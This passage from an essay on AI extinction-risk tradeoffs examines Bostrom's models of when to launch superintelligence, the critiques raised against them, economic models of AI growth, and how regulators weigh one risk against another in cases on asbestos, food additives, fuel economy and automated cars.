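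On these figures, people should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He often recommends a pause of months or a few years, though those lengths come from his life-expectancy calculations and do not carry over directly to extinction risk. The strategy works only if developers can study the system without losing control of it, and if they actually pause.

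Bostrom adds that the world might become more dangerous as AI approached this level, for example by helping more people make biological weapons or by raising the stakes between rival powers enough to cause a major war. Suppose that this raised the background hazard to 1% a year. The two-year pause would carry a background risk of about 2%, but it would still be worthwhile because it would cut the launch risk by more than 6 percentage points. But once safety progress slowed to its earlier rate, people should launch without further delay, because each extra year of waiting would reduce the launch risk by less than 0.1 points while adding almost 1 point of background risk.

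### When one risk affects another

The company's total of about 4.9% comes from multiplying the two survival probabilities, which is correct only if the model's 2% risk and the remaining 3% are independent. If the model would cause extinction only in futures where another danger would have done so anyway, the total would be 3%. If the two risks never occurred in the same future, it would be 5%.

One danger can also make another worse. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the example of a war between great powers, which would probably leave survivors but could damage cooperation and encourage reckless competition over AI. Suppose that such a war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would double the launch risk. The background hazard does not include the war, because the war would not cause extinction. But the chance of war over 20 years is about 18%, so the launch risk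 would fall from 10% to an average of about 4.3%, instead of to 3.7%. An analyst who counted only direct causes of extinction would therefore underestimate the risk of waiting.

Links between risks can also weaken the protection that a technology provides. Baum describes how geoengineering could lead to a "double catastrophe". People would cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere, and would have to keep replacing them because they last only about five or ten years. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly just when the survivors were least able to cope, and Baum thinks the combination might cause extinction. A world that depended on AI for its food supply or its defences against disease could be similarly vulnerable to a war that destroyed its data centres.

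### Accepting a large risk to avoid a larger one

Baum also describes a hard case for supporters of the net-change test. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from some other cause. The test permits launching the system, and its stronger form requires it unless there is a safer option. With eight billion people alive, whoever launched the system would impose four billion expected deaths to avoid 4.8 billion. Baum does not say whether they should launch it, only that the answer depends on the details.

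By this test, the launch is as good as a programme that cuts a natural risk of extinction from 10% to zero without endangering anyone, because both lower the total risk by ten percentage points. But in the AI case, someone has chosen to expose everyone to a 50% chance of death. A supporter can reply that everyone's chance of survival also rises, but, as with the surgeon's patient, having a good reason to accept a gamble is not the same as consenting to it.

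A more moderate position is that passing the net-change test is necessary but not sufficient. Anyone who adds a risk of extinction must lower the total risk, meet other conditions, such as political consent or a limit on added risk, and show that no safer option is available. This rule would block the launch in Baum's example if people refused it.

Following the rule and refusing the launch leaves humanity with a 60% chance of extinction rather than 50%, which someone who took maxipok as an absolute principle would find unacceptable. Those who defend the refusal also have to say whether they would still refuse if the risk of extinction were 10% with the launch and 90% without it. McCarthy's sliding scale, on which more good can justify imposing a greater risk, is compatible with refusing the launch in Baum's case but allowing it in this one.

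Even as a necessary condition, the test needs some allowance for very small risks. Häggström notes that each time he crosses a street, he has a chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, and he puts that chance above 1 in 10^30. He compares this to the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. Crossing the street fails a strict version of the test unless it reduces some other danger. Supporters of the test therefore have to set a threshold below which an increase in total risk does not count. As with a limit on added risk, many actors could each stay below that threshold while their combined risk grew large.

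## Which losses go into the total: extinction, ordinary deaths and benefits

The net-change test as described so far includes only extinction. People who argue about AI's net effect often count other things, such as deaths from ordinary disease or the benefits of a richer world, and including them can reverse the result.

Suppose launching superintelligence carries a 30% risk of killing everyone at once. If the launch succeeds, it ends every other extinction risk and cures ageing, so people live another 1,400 years on average. Without a launch, the risk of extinction this century is 6%, and people alive today have an average of 40 years left.

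| What goes into the total | No launch | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 6% | 30% |
| Expected deaths this century among people now alive | almost 8 billion | about 2.8 billion |
| Expected remaining years of life per person | 40 | 980 |

The launch makes extinction five times as likely but prevents about five billion expected deaths. The second row has to leave out people who are not yet born. If it counted their deaths, extinction would appear to save lives by preventing these people from being born.

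The two lifespans come from Bostrom's working paper on when to launch superintelligence, which makes the fullest case for counting the deaths of existing people. He notes that 170,000 people die every day. He answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The 40 years are roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. The 1,400 years assume that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

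(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97.1%.

Even a 3% chance of success gives people an expected 42 years of life, slightly more than the 40 years they already have. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

The general formula also allows for how good the years are. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then the better gamble if

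*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33.3% to 66.7% in the second.

Both results depend on everyone getting the longer life. A reader who discussed the paper with Bostrom on LessWrong asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000.

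### Waiting for a safer launch

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, given that safety work lowers the risk over time. Waiting costs lives because people keep dying of ordinary causes. If the launch risk falls at a proportional rate *r* per year, life expectancy is highest when people launch at a risk of

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This is nearly the same formula as the one for minimising extinction risk, *p* = *b* / (*r* + *b*), except that *b* is now the yearly chance that an individual dies, rather than the yearly chance that humanity does. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% extinction hazard used earlier. If the launch risk falls by 5% a year, people who want to minimise extinction risk should wait until it is about 2%, while people who want to maximise their own life expectancy should launch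 at about 32%.

Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes life after the launch is twice as good, and allows for risk aversion, meaning that the first extra decade of life is worth more than the hundredth. The table adds these refinements one at a time. The delays in it are Bostrom's figures for a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, and the break-even risks for a now-or-never choice follow from his assumptions.

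| What the model includes | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

On its own, 3% discounting lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future and now count for little. For the same reason, the exact lifespan barely matters. Extending it to a billion years would raise the break-even risk only to 45%. When a reader called the 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but said the fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years.

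The best delay is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and only years of life count. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die waiting for small improvements.

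None of these refinements makes the accepted risk small by the standards of earlier sections. If all three are included and the starting risk is 50%, people would launch after 8.4 years, at a risk of 20.6%.

Safety tests can lead people to accept more extinction risk. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, periodic tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. He counts this as an improvement because people can launch early when a system keeps passing, and for them the benefit of the time saved outweighs the added risk.

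### Individual death and extinction

Bostrom's comparison with surgery works for each living person, who will certainly die without some medical breakthrough, but not for the species, which can outlive its present members because people have children. If humanity's risk of extinction this century is 6%, humanity is more like a patient with a 94% chance of surviving the century without treatment, and few surgeons would offer that patient an operation with a 30% death rate.

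Bostrom's results therefore do not show that AI lowers the risk of extinction, and he does not claim that they do. He distinguishes a *person-affecting* perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist, from an *impersonal* one, which also considers everyone who might exist in future. He uses only the first in the paper. In a note to the online version, he says he had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left it for later work that "might never get done".

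The difference between the person-affecting and impersonal perspectives was known before the paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, records that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. Bostrom also cites his 2003 finding that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, far below the risks that counting life-years would make acceptable.

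The choice of which losses to count can change the best launch date by decades. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and the background extinction hazard is 0.1% a year. Launching after about 9 years would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, with a total extinction risk of about 32%. Waiting about 64 years would minimise the total extinction risk, to about 8%. At a yearly death rate of 2.5%, four-fifths of the people alive today would die during that longer wait. The average life expectancy of people now alive would be about 310 years, compared with about 770 with the earlier launch.

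Someone who chooses the early launch accepts an extra 24 percentage points of extinction risk to save people who would otherwise die of old age. That might be defensible, but calling it a reduction in "net risk" hides the tradeoff.

People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If the launch risk falls by 5% a year, then under his formula someone with 5 years left would have reason to launch at a risk of about 79%, while someone with 60 years left would have reason to wait until it is about 23%. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an even earlier launch. But everyone would face the same launch, so a date that suited the dying would expose children to a risk they had good reason to refuse.

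### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people whom the launch kills. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking for a 3% chance of 1,400-year lives, then under the simple model it is also worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. With eight billion people alive, that means killing about 7.8 billion to benefit 240 million. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. The reader added that the gamble is worse than the massacre for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the massacre would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

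Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say that the model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable", because it shows only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below that level and leaves out fairness, among other things. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. The massacre would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

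The first reason depends on a distinction between killing and letting die. That distinction may not help an AI developer, because a company that launches a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress. The second reason is a fair objection to the massacre, but it does little to defend the gamble, which has a 97% chance of producing equality by killing everyone.

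### What existing people want

Another objection is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, in the same LessWrong discussion, said that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. His paper concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since people who love their grandchildren have reason to want a later launch and people who love their grandparents have reason to want an earlier one. This covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out people's concern for future generations.

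Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results considerably. Another reader reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%.

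How strongly people hold such preferences is disputed. One critic called indifference to future people "sociopathic" and said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have risked humanity's survival for very slim chances of immortality. The critic also complained that the person-affecting assumption largely settles the answer and that the paper should have examined it openly. Bostrom answered that the title makes clear the paper considers only existing people, and that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that its implications are worth working out separately. He also argued that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. The critic accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different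 from not minding if there are none.

Supporters of the person-affecting view also have a serious argument. One said that if every possible future person counts equally, there are so many of them that the eight billion people alive now become almost irrelevant. It is hard to accept a view on which curing every living person of cancer barely matters. But people can reject that view and still give future generations some weight.

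Häggström's main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. When Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the odds can inform it. That is a good answer for a patient, but humanity does not yet have a comparable way to decide.

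### Longer lives without superintelligence

The models also assume that superintelligence is the main hope of a much longer life. If ordinary medical research could slow ageing, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom accepts this and says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

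He also calculates the best pause if the death rate fell to the level he expects after a successful launch. In one scenario, the system is already available, its risk starts at 50%, and safety progress is fast for about the first 16 months. The best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years with 3% discounting, or to 14.9 years with 1.5%.

One reader objected that the paper models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in longevity research. Others asked why it ignores cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but that longevity research has been slow and very few people sign up for cryonics. He gave no probability, which leaves the first objection unanswered. If the chance of a breakthrough within a few decades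 is substantial, the models overstate the harm from delay.

The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. Several readers feared that a small group might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a risk that a measure of extinction risk alone would not count. Suppose there is a probability *s* of a 1,400-year life that is as bad as the hoped-for life is good. The launch then raises expected welfare only if *x* + 2*s* is below 97%, so each percentage point of this risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk.

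### Accepting extinction risk for economic growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) models how long to leave AI on, weighing extinction risk against a different benefit, higher consumption. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

The reason is that another year of AI makes everyone richer by some percentage but puts the whole value of their lives at risk. People should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss. If *g* is the growth rate with AI, *δ* is the yearly extinction risk and *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, that happens when

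*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and it rises as people get richer. Suppose it starts at 6, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, the economy would not grow without AI, and the extinction risk is 1% a year. People should then stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

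| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Best time to run AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Changing *γ*, which describes people's tastes and not how dangerous AI is, cuts the tolerable risk from one in three to less than one in forty. When *γ* is 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-off extinction risk above about 14%, because people who are already fairly comfortable gain little from more money.

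Every row of the table fails the net-change test for extinction, because AI removes no other extinction risk in this model. The risk looks worth taking only because of the benefits of growth.

Jones's model also gives much higher tolerable risks, as Bostrom notes, when AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Someone who is already rich gains little from a second car or a larger house, but an extra healthy decade may be worth almost as much to them as the one before. If AI only halved the yearly risk of death, and people did not discount the future, the formula for life expectancy would put the break-even extinction risk at 50%, even for people who had no use for more money.

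## How health and safety regulators weigh one risk against another

Regulators used a version of the net-change test long before anyone applied it to AI. A new rule about food, cars or workplaces may reduce one danger but increase another. This is a *risk-risk tradeoff*, and comparing the two dangers before deciding is *risk-risk analysis*.

In the standard work, *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener call the danger a policy aims to reduce the *target risk* and any danger the policy creates a *countervailing risk*. They sort tradeoffs into the four types illustrated in the table, based on whether the two risks fall on the same people and whether they involve the same kind of harm.

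| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | *Risk offset*: the government bans the sweetener cyclamate as a carcinogen, and consumers turn to saccharin, which causes cancer in rats | *Risk substitution*: a water company uses less chlorine to prevent cancer, and its customers catch more infections |
| Different people | *Risk transfer*: contractors strip asbestos out of a school, so pupils breathe in less of it and the contractors breathe in more | *Risk transformation*: farmers give up a pesticide that might cause cancer in consumers and switch to one that poisons farm workers |

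Objections based on rights are strongest in the bottom row, because total deaths can fall there while some people end up in more danger than before. The AI company in the earlier example faces a risk offset, because its model would replace one chance of extinction with another for the same eight billion people.

Nobody knows how often such tradeoffs defeat the purpose of a rule. In *Redistributing Risk*, an early article on the problem, Whipple thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without causing any conspicuous new danger.

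The legal scholar Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, argued that Congress should require agencies to minimise total risk rather than just the risk they set out to regulate. He also saw that an agency could spend all its time studying side-effects and never regulate anything. How thoroughly an agency should study them depends on how many people the original danger would harm during the delay, how much the study would cost, and how likely the findings are to change the decision.

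### A legal limit of zero

The Delaney Clause, part of American food law since 1958, is an added-risk test with a limit of zero. Regulators must treat any additive that causes cancer in people or animals as unsafe. They do not consider how many cancers the additive would cause or what would replace it. Sunstein warns that people may then switch to products that do not cause cancer but carry a greater risk of some other disease.

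The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pesticide residues in food, tried to soften the rule. In 1989 California, several campaign groups and others asked it to withdraw its approval of seven pesticides in processed food. The EPA agreed that all seven caused cancer in animals but kept most of the approvals, mainly because it judged the risks *de minimis*, or too small to matter. The petitioners went to court over four of the pesticides (benomyl, trifluralin, mancozeb and phosmet) and won in 1992, and the EPA then revoked those approvals, according to its 1994 notice on the four. According to the summary of *Les v. Reilly* (1992) in ELR, a law reporter, the judges held that the EPA had no discretion once it had found that a pesticide caused cancer, however small the risk.

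Even this rule did not keep carcinogens out of food, because it did not cover raw produce. A residue within the legal limit for raw tomatoes was also legal in tomato products. The rule applied only if processing concentrated the residue above the raw limit, or if someone treated the processed food itself.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and set a single standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The act also has a narrow net-change exception. The EPA may allow a higher cancer risk than usual from an existing pesticide if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk, or if losing it would seriously disrupt the food supply. Even then, the lifetime risk may not exceed twice the usual limit. The exception thus combines a comparison of total risks with a cap on added risk, much like the moderate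 position described earlier.

The zero rule still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used a matching clause for colourings to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, because the dye causes cancer in male rats. The agency said the mechanism that causes cancer in the rats does not occur in humans.

### Asbestos and its substitutes

In 1989 the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

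One reason was that the EPA had refused to assess the products that people would use instead of asbestos, even though some were known carcinogens. The agency argued that it should not delay action on a serious, well-understood danger until it had measured the risk of every replacement. The judges answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a toxic substitute causes it. They did not expect the EPA to test every possible substitute, but it had to compare the risks once someone presented credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous.

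Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the court had little objection to banning asbestos brakes on new cars. Older cars were a harder case because engineers had designed their brakes around asbestos. A study commissioned by the EPA left it unclear whether the substitutes would be safe, yet the agency never estimated how many people might die in crashes if replacement brakes worked less well.

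The court's own arithmetic was weaker for water pipes. It compared the roughly three lives that banning asbestos pipe would save over 13 years with as many as 260 cancer deaths from vinyl chloride, which manufacturers use to make plastic pipe. But the 260 deaths seem to cover the whole plastics industry. A proper comparison would count only the deaths from the extra plastic pipe that people would buy because of the ban.

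The court also criticised the EPA for comparing only two possibilities, a complete ban and no new regulation. It said the agency had exaggerated the benefits of a ban by ignoring how existing technology could make workplaces safer. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that reduced the risk enough, so it had to examine the options in between. This requirement resembles the stronger form of the net-change test, which compares all the available acts, except that the EPA also had to consider their cost.

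Rothschild (2024) reports that after the decision, the EPA never again tried to use its powers under the original law to ban a chemical already on the market. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States.

### Fuel economy and lighter cars

American law requires each carmaker's fleet to meet an average fuel economy standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considered lowering the standard for the 1990 model year from 27.5 miles per gallon to 26.5, but decided to keep it unchanged. Two campaign groups objected that the higher standard would cause deaths by pushing people into smaller cars. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to reconsider.

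Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, broke the objection into four steps:

1. The standard affects what carmakers do.
2. One of the things they do is make their cars smaller than they otherwise would.
3. Large cars therefore become harder for consumers to get.
4. Other things being equal, a large car is safer than a small one.

NHTSA accepted the last step and had given no coherent reason to reject any of the others. It pointed out that between 1982 and 1987 average fuel economy had improved while the average weight of a new car had risen by two pounds. Williams replied that the agency needed to compare cars under a stricter standard with cars under a looser one, which a comparison between 1982 and 1987 did not do. Fuel had become cheaper and buyers wanted bigger cars, so without the standard, cars would probably have become much heavier.

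He treated new safety features the same way. Airbags might make all cars safer, but he counted them as an answer to the objection only if the fuel standard had caused carmakers to fit them.

The court did not require NHTSA to choose the option with the fewest deaths. Williams said the agency could have admitted that the standard might cause 200 to 500 deaths a year and decided that the fuel savings justified them, but it could not hide that choice. Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented because he thought the agency had adequately addressed the objection. Ford, for example, had testified that it would not change its plans for 1990 if the standard stayed the same.

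NHTSA kept the same standard, and the court upheld it in 1995, as ELR's summary of the second case records. *CEI's CAFE Litigation* (2011), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, adds that the judges were still troubled by the agency's treatment of safety. The institute brought both lawsuits, so it is not a neutral source.

Ozone near the ground damages people's lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light, so reducing it might lead to more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to consider both effects. The agency did so and proposed to keep its ozone standard because the extra harm was negligible compared with the benefits.

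### The argument that richer people are safer

Some economists argue that any expensive regulation causes deaths, even if it creates no new physical danger. Companies pass their costs on through higher prices, lower wages and fewer jobs. People with less money tend to have worse housing, fewer smoke alarms and more stress, and they die younger. *Health-health analysis* compares the lives that a rule saves directly with the lives lost because of its costs.

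Williams took up this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *International Union, UAW v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1991), a case about a rule to stop industrial machines from starting while workers repaired them. The union assumed that stricter rules would always make workers safer. In a separate opinion that no other judge joined, Williams answered that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives" and that expensive rules reduce incomes.

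The size of this effect depends on how much spending leads to one extra death. If a rule directly saves *L* lives a year, costs *C* a year, and causes one death for every *K* dollars spent, then

net lives saved = *L* − *C*/*K*.

The rule lowers total deaths only if it costs less than *K* for each life that it saves directly.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney estimated *K* at $7.25 million from data on income and death rates. But the two can be related for reasons other than low income causing deaths, such as illness making people poorer. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), note that Keeney assumed lower incomes cause deaths and did not explain how. Some later studies allowed for people's earlier health and still found an effect of income on death rates.

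The economist Kip Viscusi used a different method. If people are willing to spend about $5 million on safety to prevent one death, and 10 cents of each extra dollar of income goes on health and safety, then a $50 million loss of income removes $5 million of protective spending and leads to one more death. This makes *K* $50 million, several times Keeney's figure. In 1999 Viscusi, Randall Lutter and John Morrall estimated *K* at $15 million, partly because poorer people also smoke and drink more.

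These differences mattered in 1992, when the White House budget office used the argument against a proposed limit on air contaminants in workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) expected the rule to save 8 to 13 lives a year. The rule would cost an estimated $163 million a year. James McRae, the acting head of the budget office's regulatory review unit, wrote that if every $7.5 million of spending caused one death, the rule could kill about 22 people a year. The table repeats his calculation with the other estimates.

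| Spending per extra death (*K*) | Deaths caused by the cost | Net effect each year |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million (McRae) | 22 | 9 to 14 more deaths |
| $12.3 million (Keeney, in 1992 prices) | 13 | 0 to 5 more deaths |
| $15 million (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi) | 11 | between 3 more deaths and 2 fewer |
| $50 million (Viscusi) | 3 | 5 to 10 fewer deaths |

The rule fails badly on McRae's figure and passes easily on Viscusi's. Much of the difference comes from inflation. As Rascoff and Revesz point out, Keeney's estimate was in 1980 dollars, and prices rose by about 70% between 1980 and 1992. Correcting for inflation alone might make the rule break even.

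Sunstein recounts that OSHA found the evidence highly speculative but asked the public for more comments. Senator John Glenn called the budget office's argument an "Alice-in-Wonderland type claim", and the office retreated after a public outcry.

Sunstein still thought the effect was real enough for governments to take seriously. He reprinted a list of 37 actual and proposed regulations, of which 17 failed health-health analysis. All 17 dealt with chemicals or radiation, while every rule against fires, car crashes and other accidents passed. He also noted that the number of deaths depends on who pays. In one study, costs that fell only on the richest people caused half as many deaths as the same costs falling on the poorest.

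### Side-benefits as well as side-harms

Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk-risk analysis was biased against regulation because analysts looked for harmful side effects and ignored beneficial ones. For example, limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies to reduce greenhouse gases can also reduce ordinary air pollution.

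Suppose a rule saves 10 lives directly, and its side-effects cause 12 deaths and prevent 5 others. An analyst who counts only the harmful side-effects will report a net loss of 2 lives, when the rule saves a net 3. The net change in risk is the difference between a world with the rule and a world without it, so it includes both kinds of side-effect.

The bias also came from how others reviewed an agency's work. Rascoff and Revesz say that agencies tended to overlook both harmful and beneficial side-effects, while the White House office and the courts paid more attention to the harmful ones. Industry had an incentive to point out side-harms in court, as the asbestos manufacturers did. An agency that had not mentioned a side-benefit when it made the rule would find it hard to rely on that benefit later.

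Graham and Wiener defended the emphasis on harms by arguing that an agency that wants to pass a rule already has a reason to advertise every benefit, so outsiders need to look for the harms. This is plausible where officials know about the benefits, but an agency responsible for clean air may never think to count prevented suicides as a benefit. Graham later ran the White House office, which largely accepted the criticism in its 2003 guidance by telling agencies to consider important side-effects in both directions.

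### Automated cars and a positive balance of risks

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry proposed a net-change test for automated driving. It said governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". If the cars met this condition, the commission said, the risks that engineers could not remove were no reason to keep the cars off the road.

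Under this rule, an automated car may kill someone whom a human driver would have spared. If human drivers kill 3,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 1,000, the balance is clearly positive, but some of the 1,000 would have lived if people had kept driving. The commission accepted this reasoning for licensing a whole technology, but not for individual crashes. Programmers may try to reduce the number of injuries in general, but they may not offset victims against one another or sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk.

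The commission only advised the government, so its proposals had no legal force, but some later law has a similar basis. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In 2025 the government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

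European Union rules from 2022 suggest a target for fully automated vehicles of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. Regulators can be 95% confident that a fleet meets this target if they observe it drive for about 30 million hours without a death. Ten thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would reach that total in 300 days.

### Applying these methods to extinction risk

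None of these courts and regulators was dealing with extinction, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their methods. Williams's point about fuel economy applies directly to AI models, so if pandemic risk falls after a company releases one, only the part of the fall that the model caused counts in its favour. Vaccines might have improved anyway, just as airbags would have appeared without a fuel standard.

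The asbestos judges' objection to comparing only two possibilities also applies to a company that compares training a model now with never training it. The comparison leaves out the option of training the model after more safety work, which in the earlier example would have lowered the total risk from 4.9% to 4%. By Rascoff and Revesz's reasoning, someone who counts the pandemics that might strike while the world waits for advanced AI should also count any dangers that the delay would reduce, such as the misuse of AI to design pathogens before defences are ready.

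The argument that richer people are safer applies less well to the risk of human extinction. If AI makes people wealthier, they may live longer, but the extra wealth does not by itself lower the chance that everyone dies. An analyst would have to show that it pays for something that does, such as better surveillance for new diseases.

Regulators can also measure most of the risks they compare, using records of crashes, cancers and deaths. Even with these records, Keeney's and Viscusi's estimates differ about fourfold after adjusting for inflation. No such records exist for launching superintelligence. To be 95% confident that a launch carries less than a 2% risk of extinction, people would have to observe about 150 independent launches, none of which caused extinction.

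When millions of people drive, a lower death rate almost certainly means fewer deaths. Regulators can check the results and change a rule about brake linings if they misjudged it. Human extinction would be a single event, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A decision that lowers the risk of extinction from 6% to 4.9% might still end in extinction, and if humanity survived, the outcome would not show whether the decision had been a good one.

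Sunstein thought that officials should consider more than the number of deaths. He observed that people also care about whether a risk is involuntary, potentially catastrophic, unfairly distributed or likely to affect future generations. Extinction would be catastrophic, and involuntary for nearly everyone, whether AI or an engineered pandemic caused it. These concerns therefore do little to show which risk people should prefer to run, though they are more useful for deciding who should make that choice.

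In Sunstein's examples, a public agency makes the choice and has to give reasons. When NHTSA avoided the question of safety, two campaign groups took it to court, and the judges required it to explain its decision. If an AI company decides that its own model lowers total risk, outsiders may have no similar way to challenge the calculation, and the company stands to profit from that conclusion.

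## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict

American judges faulted two agencies for choosing poor baselines. NHTSA had compared 1987 cars with 1982 cars, and the EPA had compared an asbestos ban only with having no new rule. People who argue about AI also choose baselines, often without saying so, and their choice can change whether a decision counts as raising or lowering extinction risk.

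There are at least four kinds of baseline, and the loss attributed to a single oil spill can be different under each. Suppose a bay held 1,500 tonnes of fish in 1990 and 1,000 tonnes a year ago, when a tanker leaked oil into it. It now holds 600 tonnes. Since the leak, licensed dredging and illegal fishing have each reduced the stock by 100 tonnes, and would have done so without the leak.

| Kind of baseline | Point of comparison | Fish (tonnes) | Loss put down to the spill |
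|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The bay just before the leak | 1,000 | 400 |
| With-and-without | The bay today if the tanker had not leaked | 800 | 200 |
| Fixed-date | The bay in 1990 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Moralised | The bay today if everyone had obeyed the law | 900 | 300 |

A *before-and-after* baseline is the state of things just before the act. It is easy to measure, but here it would make the tanker's owner pay for damage caused by the dredging and the illegal fishing.

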